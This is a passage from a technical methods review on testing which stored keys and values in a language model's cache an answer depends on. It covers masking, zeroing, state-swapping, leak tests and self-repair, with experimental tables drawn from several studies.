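Zeroing a single record can also harm answers about other text. Zhou and colleagues zeroed an old record's keys, its values or both in nine models, and compared the effect with zeroing an unrelated passage of equal length. They required the lower bound of a confidence interval to show a loss of no more than 3 points in accuracy, both on unrelated questions and on questions about values that were still valid. Only Qwen3.8-27B met this requirement for all three operations, and its recurrent states remained intact. When they zeroed the keys in Llama-3.1-8B,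 the lower bound for unrelated questions was a loss of 59.5 points. A result obtained by zeroing therefore needs separate evidence that the rest of the model still works.

### When masking removes the unit as well as the number

A mask can remove information other than the fact under study, even when the model still works normally. Zhou and colleagues show this with a quantity task. In one example, an old record gives a machine's cycle duration as 159 minutes. A new record changes the number to 628 and gives the unit as unchanged. The question asks for the current duration with its unit, so the correct answer is 628 minutes. A read-time mask on the whole old record hides both the outdated number and the word "minutes".

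They tested 60 such replacements on eight models. An answer counted as complete if it had the correct number and unit in the requested format and the model then stopped. They also measured the margin between the current answer and the old one. The two middle columns show how much the mask changed each answer's average log probability, compared with masking the same number of tokens of neutral text.

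| Model | Complete answers, no mask | Change for current answer (nats) | Change for old answer (nats) | Complete answers, old record masked | Failures under the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | −3.82 | −14.73 | 23 | 37 missing or generic units |
| Qwen3-8B | 59 | −3.31 | −26.13 | 44 | 16 missing or generic units |
| Qwen3-32B | 60 | −0.86 | −8.21 | 36 | 24 missing or generic units |
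| Qwen3.8-27B | 60 | −0.57 | −8.88 | 60 | None |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | −0.48 | −7.53 | 55 | 5 wrong units |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59 | −0.18 | −7.42 | 60 | None |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 60 | +0.79 | −8.37 | 3 | 57 did not stop |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60 | −0.44 | −10.29 | 0 | 60 did not stop |

The current answer's margin over the old one rose in all eight models, by 7.06 to 22.81 nats, because the old answer lost far more probability than the current one. However, six of the models lost complete answers, 198 in total. Judging the update by the margin alone would miss these losses, because in every case the model still preferred the current answer to the old one.

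Every model gave 60 complete answers out of 60 when the mask hid only the old number and left the unit visible. The result was the same when the mask hid the whole old record but the new one stated its own unit. This second test hid the same record as the tests where models failed, so general disturbance from the mask is a poor explanation for those failures, which depended on the missing unit.

The two models that kept all their answers may not have retained the unit. Each attribute in the task had only one unit, so a model could guess "minutes" from the word "duration". Qwen3.8-27B also kept its recurrent states, and all eight models had computed later states while the unit was visible.

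### Why margins, answers and stopping need separate scores

Leaving out the formatting around the answer, the log probability of a complete response has three parts:

$$\log P(628) + \log P(\text{minutes} \mid 628) + \log P(\text{stop} \mid 628\ \text{minutes})$$

The margin compares this answer with 159 minutes. Both answers contain "minutes", so a mask that makes that word less likely can lower both scores by a similar amount. If the mask lowers the probability of "minutes" from 0.9 to 0.1 after either number, each answer loses 2.2 nats and the margin stays the same. Zhou and colleagues also left the stop token out of the candidates' scores, so their margin could not detect a model that failed to stop.

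The current answer's log probability is a better warning than the margin, but it is still incomplete. Zhou and colleagues used a threshold chosen on the other seven models and flagged 86 of the 95 losses that involved a missing, generic or wrong unit. The same threshold caught only 1 of 103 cases in which a Gemma model gave the complete correct answer and then kept writing. It also flagged 115 of 280 answers that were still correct, so the generated text needs its own score.

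That score depends on the marking rule. With the old record masked, Qwen3-8B often wrote units in another accepted form, such as "V" instead of "volts". Exact matching accepted only 3 of its 60 answers, so a researcher using it would have reported a collapse from 59 to 3. A rule that allowed equivalent units accepted 44. Both Gemma models and Qwen3-32B wrapped their answers in code formatting marks, so a strict parser gave all three models zero even without a mask.

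Responses that reach the token limit without stopping need to be counted separately, because a long answer may still contain the right information. The Gemma models had 256 tokens for an answer that needs fewer than 20, so a slightly higher limit would hardly have helped. In other tasks, the limit may cut off an answer in progress. On the Wikipedia questions, where masking whole revisions reduced Qwen3.8-27B's score to 14.1%, the share of responses that hit the limit rose from 11.8% to 40.7% for that model and from 18.9% to 64.4% for Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Part of the loss on those questions therefore came from unfinished answers.

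In a third task from Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B answered questions about long lists of accumulated facts. Masking outdated facts made 43 previously complete answers incomplete. In 37 of these, the model hit the length limit while repeatedly checking the records, and in 27 of those 37 it had already mentioned the right answer. The model also misread the facts in some responses, so a longer limit would not have fixed all of them.

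### Checks on the rest of the model

Each of the following checks catches a particular failure. They should use the same mask and the same cases as the main test.

#### Questions about other sentences

The model should still answer questions about text that remains visible. Testing this can reveal a general loss of the ability to find information in the prompt, follow the answer format or stop. In the quantity task, the text also contained a sentence about an inspection label. With the old record masked, seven of the eight models answered all 240 label questions correctly, including both Gemma models, which had failed almost every quantity question under the same kind of mask. The Gemma models' trouble with stopping was therefore specific to the quantity questions.

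The extra questions should resemble the main one. If the main question asks for the secret code, a suitable extra sentence is "The badge colour is: teal", with a question about the badge's colour. Placing one such sentence early in the text and another late is useful because disrupting attention sinks can leave recent items unaffected. The margins on these questions are also worth recording.

#### Fluency on unrelated text

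A model whose states have become incoherent may lose the ability to write ordinary language. To detect this, a researcher can append a fixed paragraph on another subject, keep the mask on and measure how well the model predicts each word. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(w_j \mid \text{earlier text})\right)$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are the paragraph's tokens. If the average negative log probability rises from 2.50 to 2.55, perplexity rises from 12.2 to 12.8, a slight change. A rise to 4.50 gives a perplexity of 90 and suggests serious damage.

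Fluency should be scored on a paragraph that a person wrote, not on the model's own output. After zeroing, Qwen3-4B wrote "The original cost of the dog dog dog" and kept repeating "dog". Once such a loop starts, the model gives each further "dog" a high probability, so its own output could get an excellent fluency score.

#### Types of error

Two masks that produce equally many wrong answers may have done different things. Sorting the errors makes this visible.

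| Type of output | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | UNKNOWN in place of an inspection label | Missing information, or a shift towards the option to abstain |
| Plausible wrong answer | A price of $90 after a 30% discount on $100 | Missing or altered details in a model that still works on the task |
| Right content, wrong form | A correct formula in a function with the wrong name | Loss of the instructions about form |
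| Right answer, then no stop | The complete quantity followed by more text | Disturbed stopping |
| Repetition or gibberish | "dog dog dog" | Damage to the model's ability to generate text |

The price and the misnamed function come from Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues' filler condition, which replaced layers 27 and above at the start of the answer. Zeroing produced loops on the same problems. Both count as failures in an accuracy score, but only the filler outputs look like they came from a model that lacks some details of the question.

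The never-shown baseline, in which the code was never in the text, is a useful comparison. If the source mask only removed the code, the model should make roughly the same kinds of errors under the mask as in the baseline. Suppose the model picks another plausible code in nine out of ten baseline errors, but half its errors under the mask are loops. The mask would then have damaged the model, even if accuracy were the same in both conditions.

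Abstentions are harder to interpret. A model that outputs UNKNOWN may have lost the fact, but masking 31 tokens of filler also made Llama-3.2-3B abstain about a label that it could still report when the question pointed to the right sentence. Repeating the question without the option to abstain helps distinguish the two cases.

#### Readouts of untouched information

Probes can test whether other information in the hidden states survives the mask. In the dialogue experiments of *Lost with a Map*, masking a value such as a price range sharply lowered the models' accuracy on that value. The researchers had trained linear probes to predict which domains, requests and slots were active in the conversation, using the hidden state at the last position before the model acts. They applied the same fixed probes with and without the mask.

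The predictions of slot presence (whether the user had set any condition on a field such as price range) agreed in 98.1% to 98.7% of cases. Agreement on requests and domains was similarly high. The mask therefore removed the specific value but left broader information about the conversation nearly unchanged at that position. Widespread damage to the hidden states would probably have changed these predictions too.

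A probe can make the same mistake twice, so high agreement between its predictions does not show that they are accurate. The slot probes were moderately accurate to begin with, with F1 scores (which penalise both missed and false detections) of .752 to .808. If most slots are inactive, predicting "inactive" every time would also produce high agreement. Reporting agreement separately for active slots avoids this problem.

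#### Restoring access

After a read-time mask, the researcher can lift the mask and ask the question again from the stored cache. The model should give its original answer with the same scores. If it doesn't, the software has probably changed the cache instead of hiding part of it, or one test has affected the next. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that the stored keys and values were unchanged in all 828 combinations of model and text they checked. In a smaller sample, running the conditions in reverse order gave identical scores.

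Unmasking the whole sentence mainly tests the software, while unmasking part of it gives more evidence about the cause of an error. In the quantity task, unmasking the unit while the old number stayed hidden recovered every complete answer. In the running example, if the answer returns when the researcher unmasks ER but keeps "The secret code is:" hidden, losing those other tokens was not enough to cause the failure. If the answer returns when the first token is unmasked and ER stays hidden, the mask had probably removed a sink, and the model was getting the code by relay.

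### The leak test

The checks so far test whether the mask did too much, whereas a leak test checks whether it still lets information from the source sentence through. The test uses an early mask that covers every layer, every head and every later token. Replacing the source sentence's words with others that take up the same number of tokens should then leave the model's scores for all later tokens unchanged.

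Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two prompts, identical except at the source positions $S$. Under an early mask, no hidden state outside $S$ depends on the source's tokens at any layer, so those states are the same in both runs. The model computes its logits at each later position from the last of these states. If $u_{t,w}$ is the final logit for token $w$ at position $t$, it follows that

$$D = \max_{t > S,\ w} \big|\,u_{t,w}(x) - u_{t,w}(x')\,\big| = 0$$

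where $t > S$ means every position after the source. A clear non-zero $D$ reveals a path that the mask missed, such as a head that the software skipped. It can also reveal that the new words changed how the tokenizer split the neighbouring text.

Rounding can make $D$ slightly larger than zero. Zhou and colleagues compared a cached run with a run from scratch on nine examples in 16-bit arithmetic. The largest difference in the logits ranged from 0.19 to 0.89, although the answers were the same. A tolerance of 0.89 would be far too loose for a leak test, since raising one token's logit by that much multiplies its odds against another token by about 2.4. The two prompts should instead go through the same code in the same way. Running the first prompt twice then shows how much rounding noise to expect, which is often zero.

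Several precautions make the test more informative:

- Fix the text after the source in both runs. If the model writes its own, one different word changes everything that follows.
- Compare the scores at every later position, because a leak at "roads" may not alter the final answer.
- Make the same swap without the mask and confirm that the scores change.
- Unmask one layer on purpose and confirm that the test fails.
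- Try several swaps, including unusual words, in case one pair happens to produce similar keys and values.

A hybrid model should fail the test if the mask covers only its attention layers, because its recurrent layers still carry the source's words forward.

The test needs a change for read-time masks. The filler's states were computed while ER was visible, so they differ when the code does, even if the mask works. The researcher can keep those states from the original run and swap only the keys and values at the source's positions. If the mask works, later question tokens cannot read the swapped keys and values, so their scores should stay the same. This version checks whether the mask blocks direct reading, but it does not detect copies relayed through the filler.

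### Problems that can pass every check

The leak test cannot detect a damaged model, because a model that answers "dog dog dog" to both versions of the prompt has a $D$ of zero. The test also cannot detect a second copy of the code elsewhere in the text, because that copy is the same in both prompts.

The other checks can miss damage that affects only the main question. The filler mask that made Llama-3.2-3B abstain when asked about inspection labels did not harm its answers about the old machine record, so a check of the machine record alone would have missed the problem. Adding more check questions reduces this risk but does not remove it, because none of them is the main question.

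An average can also hide the cases that matter. In the dialogue experiment, agreement of .981 to .987 means that roughly one in every 50 to 80 slot predictions changed. If those changes were concentrated in conversations where the model also lost the value, it might have lost some of those values because masking disrupted it more broadly. Calculating agreement separately for those conversations would show whether the changes were concentrated there.

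The checks also cannot show how much of a wrong answer is due to missing information and how much is due to disturbance. Li and Janson note that even their best constant may mislead the model, since every possible value might convey something. A mask may mislead it too, because a model trained on ordinary text is not used to a stretch of positions that no later token can attend to. If the mask is applied early, this gap affects the computation of every later state.

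## Replacing the sentence's states instead of hiding them

Replacing keys and values avoids the gap that a mask leaves in the text. The researcher replaces those stored for the code ER with those from a text in which the code is QT, asks the question, and checks whether the model now answers QT.

Hiding the sentence tests whether access to its stored keys and values is necessary for the model to answer correctly. If we instead replace them and leave the rest of the cache unchanged, we can test whether their content is sufficient to determine the answer.

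A model can need a token that holds no information about the code. For example, the marker that opens a text often acts as an attention sink, so masking it can ruin an answer. But nothing comes before the marker, so its keys and values are the same in every text, and swapping them between two texts changes nothing. A model can also read the code from its source without needing the source, if it has relayed the code to later tokens. Suppose it normally reads ER directly from the source and uses a copy at "roads" only when the source is masked. Masking the source would then leave the answer correct, while swapping the source's keys and values would change the answer to QT.

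Swapping also allows a more specific prediction than masking. A damaged model may answer UNKNOWN, repeat a word or give any wrong code, but the damage shouldn't make QT more likely than any other wrong code. If the researcher repeats the swap with other codes, the answer should change to match each one.

### A swap step by step

The text under test is the recipient, and the text that supplies the new states is the donor. (Some papers call the donor the "source", and others use that word for the recipient.) For the running example, the procedure is:

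1. Write two texts that differ only in the code, ER in the recipient and QT in the donor. The codes must have the same number of tokens, so that all later tokens keep their positions.
2. Run the model on both texts up to the question and keep both caches.
3. Copy the donor's keys and values for the source sentence, in every layer and head, into the same positions of the recipient's cache.
4. Process the question with the altered cache. Record the answer and the margin, $\log P(\text{QT}) - \log P(\text{ER})$.
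5. Restore the recipient's own keys and values and confirm that the original scores return.

The words "The secret code is:" come before the code, so their keys and values are identical in the two caches. The swap changes only the keys and values at the code's position and at any later token in the sentence, such as a full stop.

The filler's states still come from the recipient text, so the altered cache may hold QT at the source and a copy of ER at "roads". If the model keeps answering ER, the copies may have outweighed the source, as in Li's refund prompt. So an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignores the source in ordinary use.

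### Swapping a value in a conversation

*Lost with a Map* also includes a large swap experiment. For each test case, the researchers built a second, donor conversation with the same number of tokens but a different value for one field, such as the price range. At one early layer, chosen in advance, they replaced the hidden states over the original value with those from the donor conversation. They measured the donor value's margin over the original. The table shows four of the eight models.

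| Model | Cases | Margin before | Margin after | Answers with donor value | Answers with original value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 798 | −4.2 | +4.4 | 12.3% → 60.0% | 52.6% → 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 836 | −4.9 | +3.8 | 8.5% → 62.4% | 62.0% → 8.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 685 | −3.5 | +3.1 | 11.4% → 66.6% | 63.4% → 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 801 | −7.4 | +6.8 | 9.7% → 67.0% | 65.3% → 10.5% |

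In each of the eight models, tested on 678 to 839 cases, the margin rose by 6.55 to 14.22 nats and changed sign. The models gave the donor value in 8.5% to 12.3% of cases before the swap and in 57.5% to 67.0% after it.

Assuming that no answer contained both values, 25.0% to 35.1% of answers contained neither before the swap, compared with 22.5% to 32.3% after it. The swap mostly exchanged one value for the other without adding unrelated errors, which suggests that it did not simply damage the models.

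Three controls tested whether any change to the hidden states would do the same. One put a random vector of matching size at the value's position, and another put the states of an unrelated field there. The third put the correct donor states at a neighbouring span that held no value. All three weakened the models' preference for the original value, but none reversed it. The real swap moved the margin by 4.01 to 10.75 nats more than the controls did. A weaker preference for the original value is poor evidence by itself, because even a random vector can cause it.

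The swap had some side effects. Predictions of which fields were active agreed with the normal run in at least 98.8% of cases, but predictions of the values of other active fields agreed in only 90.8% to 94.4%.

In this experiment, unlike a swap in a finished cache, the researchers changed the hidden states at an early layer, and the change carried through to the keys and values of every layer above. As the model processed later tokens, they attended to the altered states and could copy the donor value too. The experiment shows that the content at that place in the conversation largely decides the answer, but not whether the model reads it there directly or gets it from later tokens that copied it.

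### When only the answer reads the donor

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, changed only what the answer's own positions read. They trained small 10-layer transformers to find digit $D$ of a number $N$ written in base $B$, counting from 0 at the right. For example, 23 in base 5 is 43, so the answer is 3 for $D=0$ and 4 for $D=1$. The models were 99.83% accurate on combinations of numbers and bases held out from training.

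The answer has a simple formula:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

With $N=23$, $B=5$ and $D=1$, the quotient is 4.6. Rounding down gives 4, and the remainder after dividing 4 by 5 is also 4. A linear probe predicted the quotient from the hidden state at $D$'s position with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. This suggests the model computes the quotient there and then passes it to the answer.

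Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the answer's positions to $D$'s position in every layer, and accuracy fell to 32.06%. The model evidently needed something from that position, but this result doesn't show whether it needed the finished quotient or just the value of $D$.

They then let the answer's positions read a donor's keys and values for $D$'s position, again in every layer, and left all other states alone. If the answer depends on the quotient, a donor that differs only in $N$ should change the answer. For example, a donor with $N=8$ has a quotient of 1.6, so the model should answer 1 instead of 4.

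| Donor differs in | Model keeps its original answer | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ only | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ only | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ only | 0% | 99.84% |

The answer depended only on $D$ from this position, even though the probe could find the quotient there. A researcher can identify which part of the content matters by using several donors that each change one thing. For the secret code, one donor could change the code and another the wording around it.

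Swapping a single layer had a weaker effect. When Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values only in layer 1, the most sensitive layer, the three separately trained models gave the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases on average, ranging from 42.72% to 81.13%. As with masking, swapping one layer leaves the original information available in the others.

The answer came immediately after $D$ in these prompts, so no filler tokens could hold a copy of the original $D$. This helps explain why the full swap worked so completely. In a prompt with hundreds of filler tokens, the same swap could leave a mixture of old and new information.

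### Keys, values or both

The worked example from the section on masks shows what each kind of swap changes. ER's score of 3 gave it an attention weight of 0.553. Suppose QT's key would score 2.8 with the same query.

| Swapped at the code's position | Attention weight | Value that the head receives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.553 | ER's |
| Key only | 0.503 | ER's |
| Value only | 0.553 | QT's |
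| Key and value | 0.503 | QT's |

Swapping only the key changes how strongly the head attends to the position, but it still gets ER's content. Swapping only the value gives it QT's content at the original attention weight. For two codes in the same sentence, the values should therefore matter far more than the keys, as Dinh and colleagues found in their swaps between factual and counterfactual prompts.

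Keys could matter more if the texts differ in a label. Suppose the recipient gives ER as the door code and QT as the gate code, the donor swaps the two labels, and the question asks for the door code. The keys at the codes' positions may carry the labels. Replacing only those keys with the donor's could then make the question's query attend to QT, even though the values at both positions are unchanged.

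*SCIT* (Ding, Huang and Yang, 2026) tested keys and values separately in models that do part of their reasoning in continuous vectors, called latent steps, instead of written words. The model takes six latent steps before it answers, and each adds keys and values to the cache as a token would. In one problem, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13 balls in total. The donor's latent steps come from a problem that leaves her with 11 red balls. If those steps carry that number, the recipient's answer should become 11 + 8 = 19.

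The next table gives the share of problems in which the expected new answer scored highest among a fixed set of candidates. The model is GPT-2 trained with a method called CODI.

| Replaced at the latent steps | Swap after step 5 | Swap after step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 0% | 0% |
| Values | 75.0% | 100% |
| Keys and values | 58.3% | 100% |

Swapping only the values was sufficient, but swapping only the keys was not. Ding and colleagues point out that a split swap creates an artificial state, because a normal run never pairs a key from one problem with a value from another. Keys may still be important despite the failure of the key swap, because in the value swap the recipient's own keys still determined how much the model read from each position.

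Their controls show a problem with scoring only a fixed list of candidate answers. In one test they replaced both the values in the last four layers and the current hidden state. Replacing the hidden state alone had no effect at this step. With the correct donor, the expected answer scored highest in 98.3% of cases, and the model wrote it in 96.7% when it could answer freely. With a random donor problem, the expected answer still scored highest in 58.3% of cases, but the model wrote it in only 5.0%. A disturbed model often scores a number outside the list higher, and comparing only four candidates hides this. In the running example, it would help to let the model write its answer as well as score the four codes.

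Ding and colleagues tested necessity separately, by inserting values from a random problem and checking whether the original answer remained the top candidate. In the CODI model, it did so in only 21.1% of cases, whereas random keys changed no answers. In a second GPT-2 model, built with a related method, the correct donor again changed the answer reliably, but the original answer remained the top candidate in 60.6% of cases when random values were inserted. Ding and colleagues therefore claimed both sufficiency and necessity only for the CODI model.

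The location of the decisive information also varied between models. In competent models with 8 billion parameters, swapping the latent steps' keys and values had no effect, while swapping the prompt's changed essentially every answer. Ding and colleagues also trained three new CODI models that solved at least 93.8% of the original problems. In these models, swapping only the latent steps or only the prompt produced the expected answer in at most 42.7% of cases, while swapping both did so in at least 86.5%. So swapping only one region can fail because the rest of the decisive information is elsewhere. The same could happen if the secret code is stored partly at ER's own position and partly in copies across the filler.

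### Information that the words do not reveal

In the running example, the code appears in the text. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested information that was only in the stored states. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 64-layer model, and two conversation turns with fixed wording.

To represent a concept such as cats, they compared the model's hidden states on prompts to talk about cats with its hidden states on prompts to talk about anything. This gave a steering vector, which is a direction in the space of hidden states. They added the vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model built the cache for the first turn, then stopped adding it. In the second turn, they asked the model whether someone had injected a concept and measured the probability of "yes" as the next token.

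When the prompt only described the procedure, the injection raised this probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how cached states could carry such information, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. These figures are averages over nine concepts. The words were identical with and without the injection, so the difference must have come from the keys and values stored during the first turn.

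On factual questions with clear answers, the injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 points, which suggests that it didn't make the model more likely to say "yes" to everything. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on the question about injections. But on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the injection changed the probability by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts it affected these questions more than the one about injections. Some of the effect may therefore reflect the model's uncertainty about the answer.

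Reporting that something happened is also easier than identifying it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and examined which number it favoured. Under the best of 24 prompts, it correctly picked programming 99.9% of the time, death 89% and truth 86%, but never cats or bread. Its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. The prompt that produced the 39.9% figure gave only 1.05 bits.

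These identification scores come from layers near the end of the model, where the researchers converted the hidden state directly into token probabilities. The signal weakened in the last few layers, so the model's actual answers would identify the concept less well. In Qwen, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification, but two larger models showed no significant link. In one of them, Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected by chance.

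The experiment is thus good evidence that stored states can affect an answer by carrying information absent from the text. It does not show which positions the model needed, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues altered the states throughout the first turn, and the model could have drawn on any of them in the second.

### Combining a swap with a read-time mask

A swap and a mask together can isolate relayed information. The researcher lets the model process the ER text and the QT text normally, each with its own filler states. A read-time mask then hides the source sentence from all the question's tokens in both texts. Write $m$ for the margin $\log P(\text{ER}) - \log P(\text{QT})$. The quantity of interest is

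$$\Delta = m(\text{ER text}) - m(\text{QT text})$$

The filler and the question have the same words and positions in both texts, and the question's tokens can't attend to the code. The code can therefore affect them only through the keys and values of the tokens between the code and the question. In a standard transformer, those keys and values can differ between the two texts only if the tokens received information from the code, directly or through other tokens. Any $\Delta$ beyond rounding error must therefore come from relay. With an early mask, $\Delta$ should be zero, which is the leak test from the previous section.

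The following figures are invented.

| Mask | Margin in the ER text | Margin in the QT text | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.0 | −7.0 | 15.0 |
| Read-time | +2.0 | +0.8 | 1.2 |
| Early | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

With the read-time mask on, the model prefers ER in both texts. A researcher who tested only the ER text would see a correct answer and might conclude that the code had survived in the filler. Testing the QT text as well shows that the model leans towards ER whichever code the text contains, and that the relayed information shifts the margin by only 1.2 nats. If the margin in the QT text had been −1.0, the relayed information would have decided the answer.

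In *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar rule for tests of long-term memory. They pair each text with a copy that differs only in the target value, and count the value as retained only if the output changes accordingly. This keeps lucky guesses from being counted as memory.

Comparing two texts under the same mask also removes much of the general disturbance, because hiding the sentence should affect both texts in roughly the same way. The gap $R$ between read-time and early masks doesn't have this advantage, because only the early mask changes how the model processes the filler. For $\Delta$, the model processes both texts in full before the mask applies.

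The two texts must differ only at the source. If a later note repeats the code and the researcher changes the code there too, $\Delta$ will include the effect of reading the note. A full stop left outside the masked span would also add to $\Delta$.

$\Delta$ may reflect only part of the code. If the filler carried just the code's first letter, changing ER to QT would move the margin, but changing ER to EX would not. Testing several pairs of codes, including similar ones, can show how much detail survived. A $\Delta$ of zero doesn't rule out a copy that the model doesn't use for this question, so other wordings are worth trying.

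A further swap can locate the copies. The researcher keeps the source hidden and replaces the keys and values of one group of filler tokens in the ER text with those from the QT text. If the margin moves towards QT when the group includes "roads" but doesn't change when the group leaves it out, "roads" probably holds a copy that the model uses to answer the question.

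## What each pattern of results allows one to conclude

Take again the invented scores of 92% with nothing hidden, 90% with filler hidden and 27% with a read-time mask on the source. The natural conclusion is that the answers depended on the keys and values stored for the source sentence. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The mask blocked the intended access.
2. The mask did little else.
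3. The answer was not available by another route.
4. The model did not compensate.
5. Therefore, the answer depended on the source's own states.

The result determines which premises matter most. If accuracy falls, the main worry is that the mask blocked the wrong thing or damaged the model. A spare copy of the code can't explain the fall, since it would help keep accuracy up, and can only make the fall smaller. If accuracy doesn't fall, the main worry is that spare copies or compensation are hiding a real dependence.

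### Premise 1: the mask blocked the intended access

Masking a passage completely in some layers can still leave its information available. *The Right Source Is Not Enough* (2026) tests models that take speech as input, and its mask stops every position after an irrelevant passage from attending to that passage in layers 18 to 35. Layers 0 to 17 run normally, so later positions may already have taken in information from the passage by layer 18. An effect that survives the mask therefore need not come from continued reading.

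The leak test is the best reply, because it checks directly whether any information gets past the mask. A leak can also only make the source sentence look less important than it is. If accuracy still falls to the guessing rate, any information that leaked didn't help the model answer the question. An undetected leak is therefore much more serious when the model still answers correctly.

### Premise 2: the mask did little else

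Even when masking filler text is harmless, masking this particular sentence might harm the model in a way that no control reproduces. Comparing the masked score with the baseline where the model never saw the sentence doesn't rule this out, since a broken model choosing among four codes would also score about 25%.

Ruling out damage to the model requires several tests that a damaged model would be unlikely to pass all of. The model should still answer questions about other sentences, make the same kinds of errors as in the never-shown baseline, and switch to QT when the researcher swaps in QT's states.

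It also helps to hide similar text while leaving the part the question needs visible. Zhou and colleagues did this with stories about people who move around and carry objects, spread through 32,000 tokens of book text. The questions were about where an object had been earlier. One mask hid all but each person's last movement. Another also left visible the movements needed to work out where the objects went.

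| Model | Nothing hidden | Only last movements visible | Needed movements also visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33 | 16 | 31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 | 6 | 22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 15 | 39 |

The figures are correct answers out of 100. Masking the same number of tokens in unrelated book text changed them by at most three. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the gentler mask hid fewer records, but general disturbance is a poor explanation for losses of 17 to 25 answers.

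### Premise 3: the answer was not available by another route

The never-shown baseline measures the combined effect of hints in the text and facts the model learned in training, so researchers don't need to list them all, which would be impossible. Masking the sentence early prevents later tokens from relaying copies of its information.

Redundancy is harder to deal with. Suppose the text states the code in two sentences, $A$ and $B$, and either one is enough.

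| Hidden from all later tokens | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 0 |
| $A$ | 90% | 0 |
| $B$ | 90% | 0 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 25% | 65 points |

Masking either sentence changes nothing, while masking both removes everything the text contributed. A researcher who tested the sentences one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The mistake is to treat the effects as if they added up. The amount by which they don't is the interaction

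$$I_{AB} = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B$$

where $E$ is the loss from hiding the sentences in the subscript. Here it is 65 − 0 − 0 = 65 points. For two sentences that contribute independently, it would be zero. The answer depends on having at least one of the two sentences, which is a fact about the pair that no single mask can reveal.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that methods that remove one cause at a time systematically miss redundant causes. In overdetermination, several sufficient causes are active together, as they would be if the model read two copies of the code at the same time. In preemption, one active cause keeps another from acting, so the second becomes visible only after the researcher removes the first. An example would be a copy at "roads" that the model reads only when it cannot attend to ER.

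If the context holds three copies of the information and each is sufficient for the answer, hiding any two changes nothing, so it is better to begin by hiding every plausible copy together. If accuracy falls, the researcher can make one copy visible at a time, and each one that restores the answer is sufficient. If none does, the information needed is spread over several places. *KisMATH* (2025) uses a group mask on school mathematics problems, hiding the tokens of a whole path of reasoning steps from the rest of the solution. The mask significantly raised the model's uncertainty about the answer. A group mask detects dependence shared among the steps, but it doesn't show which of them the model needed.

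### Premise 4: the model did not compensate

Removing part of a network can change what the other parts do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added to the original answer's logit. In one example, replacing layer 18's output made layer 20 add much more than usual. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

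If later layers made up for about 70% of the loss, removing a layer that adds 4 to the answer's logit would lower the final logit by only about 1.2. The layer's direct effect, measured with everything else held fixed, is 4, while its total effect, which includes the response of later layers, is about 1.2. McGrath and colleagues warn against taking a small total effect as proof that a component is unimportant.

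Later work found that this self-repair is widespread but irregular. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes and ran the models on ordinary training text. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, though it sometimes more than made up for the loss.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe three heads in GPT-2 small that help to write "Mary" after the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing all three changed the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. While the main heads are in place, a fully inactive backup can look just like an irrelevant head. Gong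 and colleagues therefore ranked heads by how much more their removal mattered once the main heads were gone. This ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665.

Researchers disagree about whether such parts really switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are counterweights, which oppose a signal all the time and push back less when it weakens. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the preference for the correct verdict. They then varied this signal in steps, from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through zero to its reverse ($\lambda = -1$), and fitted

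$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $E_r$ is the support that a later unit $r$ gives to the correct verdict. A backup that switches on would stay flat until the signal became weak enough and then rise. Instead, 68 of 81 units responded steadily to the signal, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well. The slope $\gamma_r$ was negative for 52 of them, as it should be for a counterweight. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units for their links to words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

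Both mechanisms may exist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads one at a time from the small model Pythia-410M. As the removals went on, backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it. Cutting only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads lifted the suppression but did not make the backup heads contribute more, which suggests that the two responses have different triggers.

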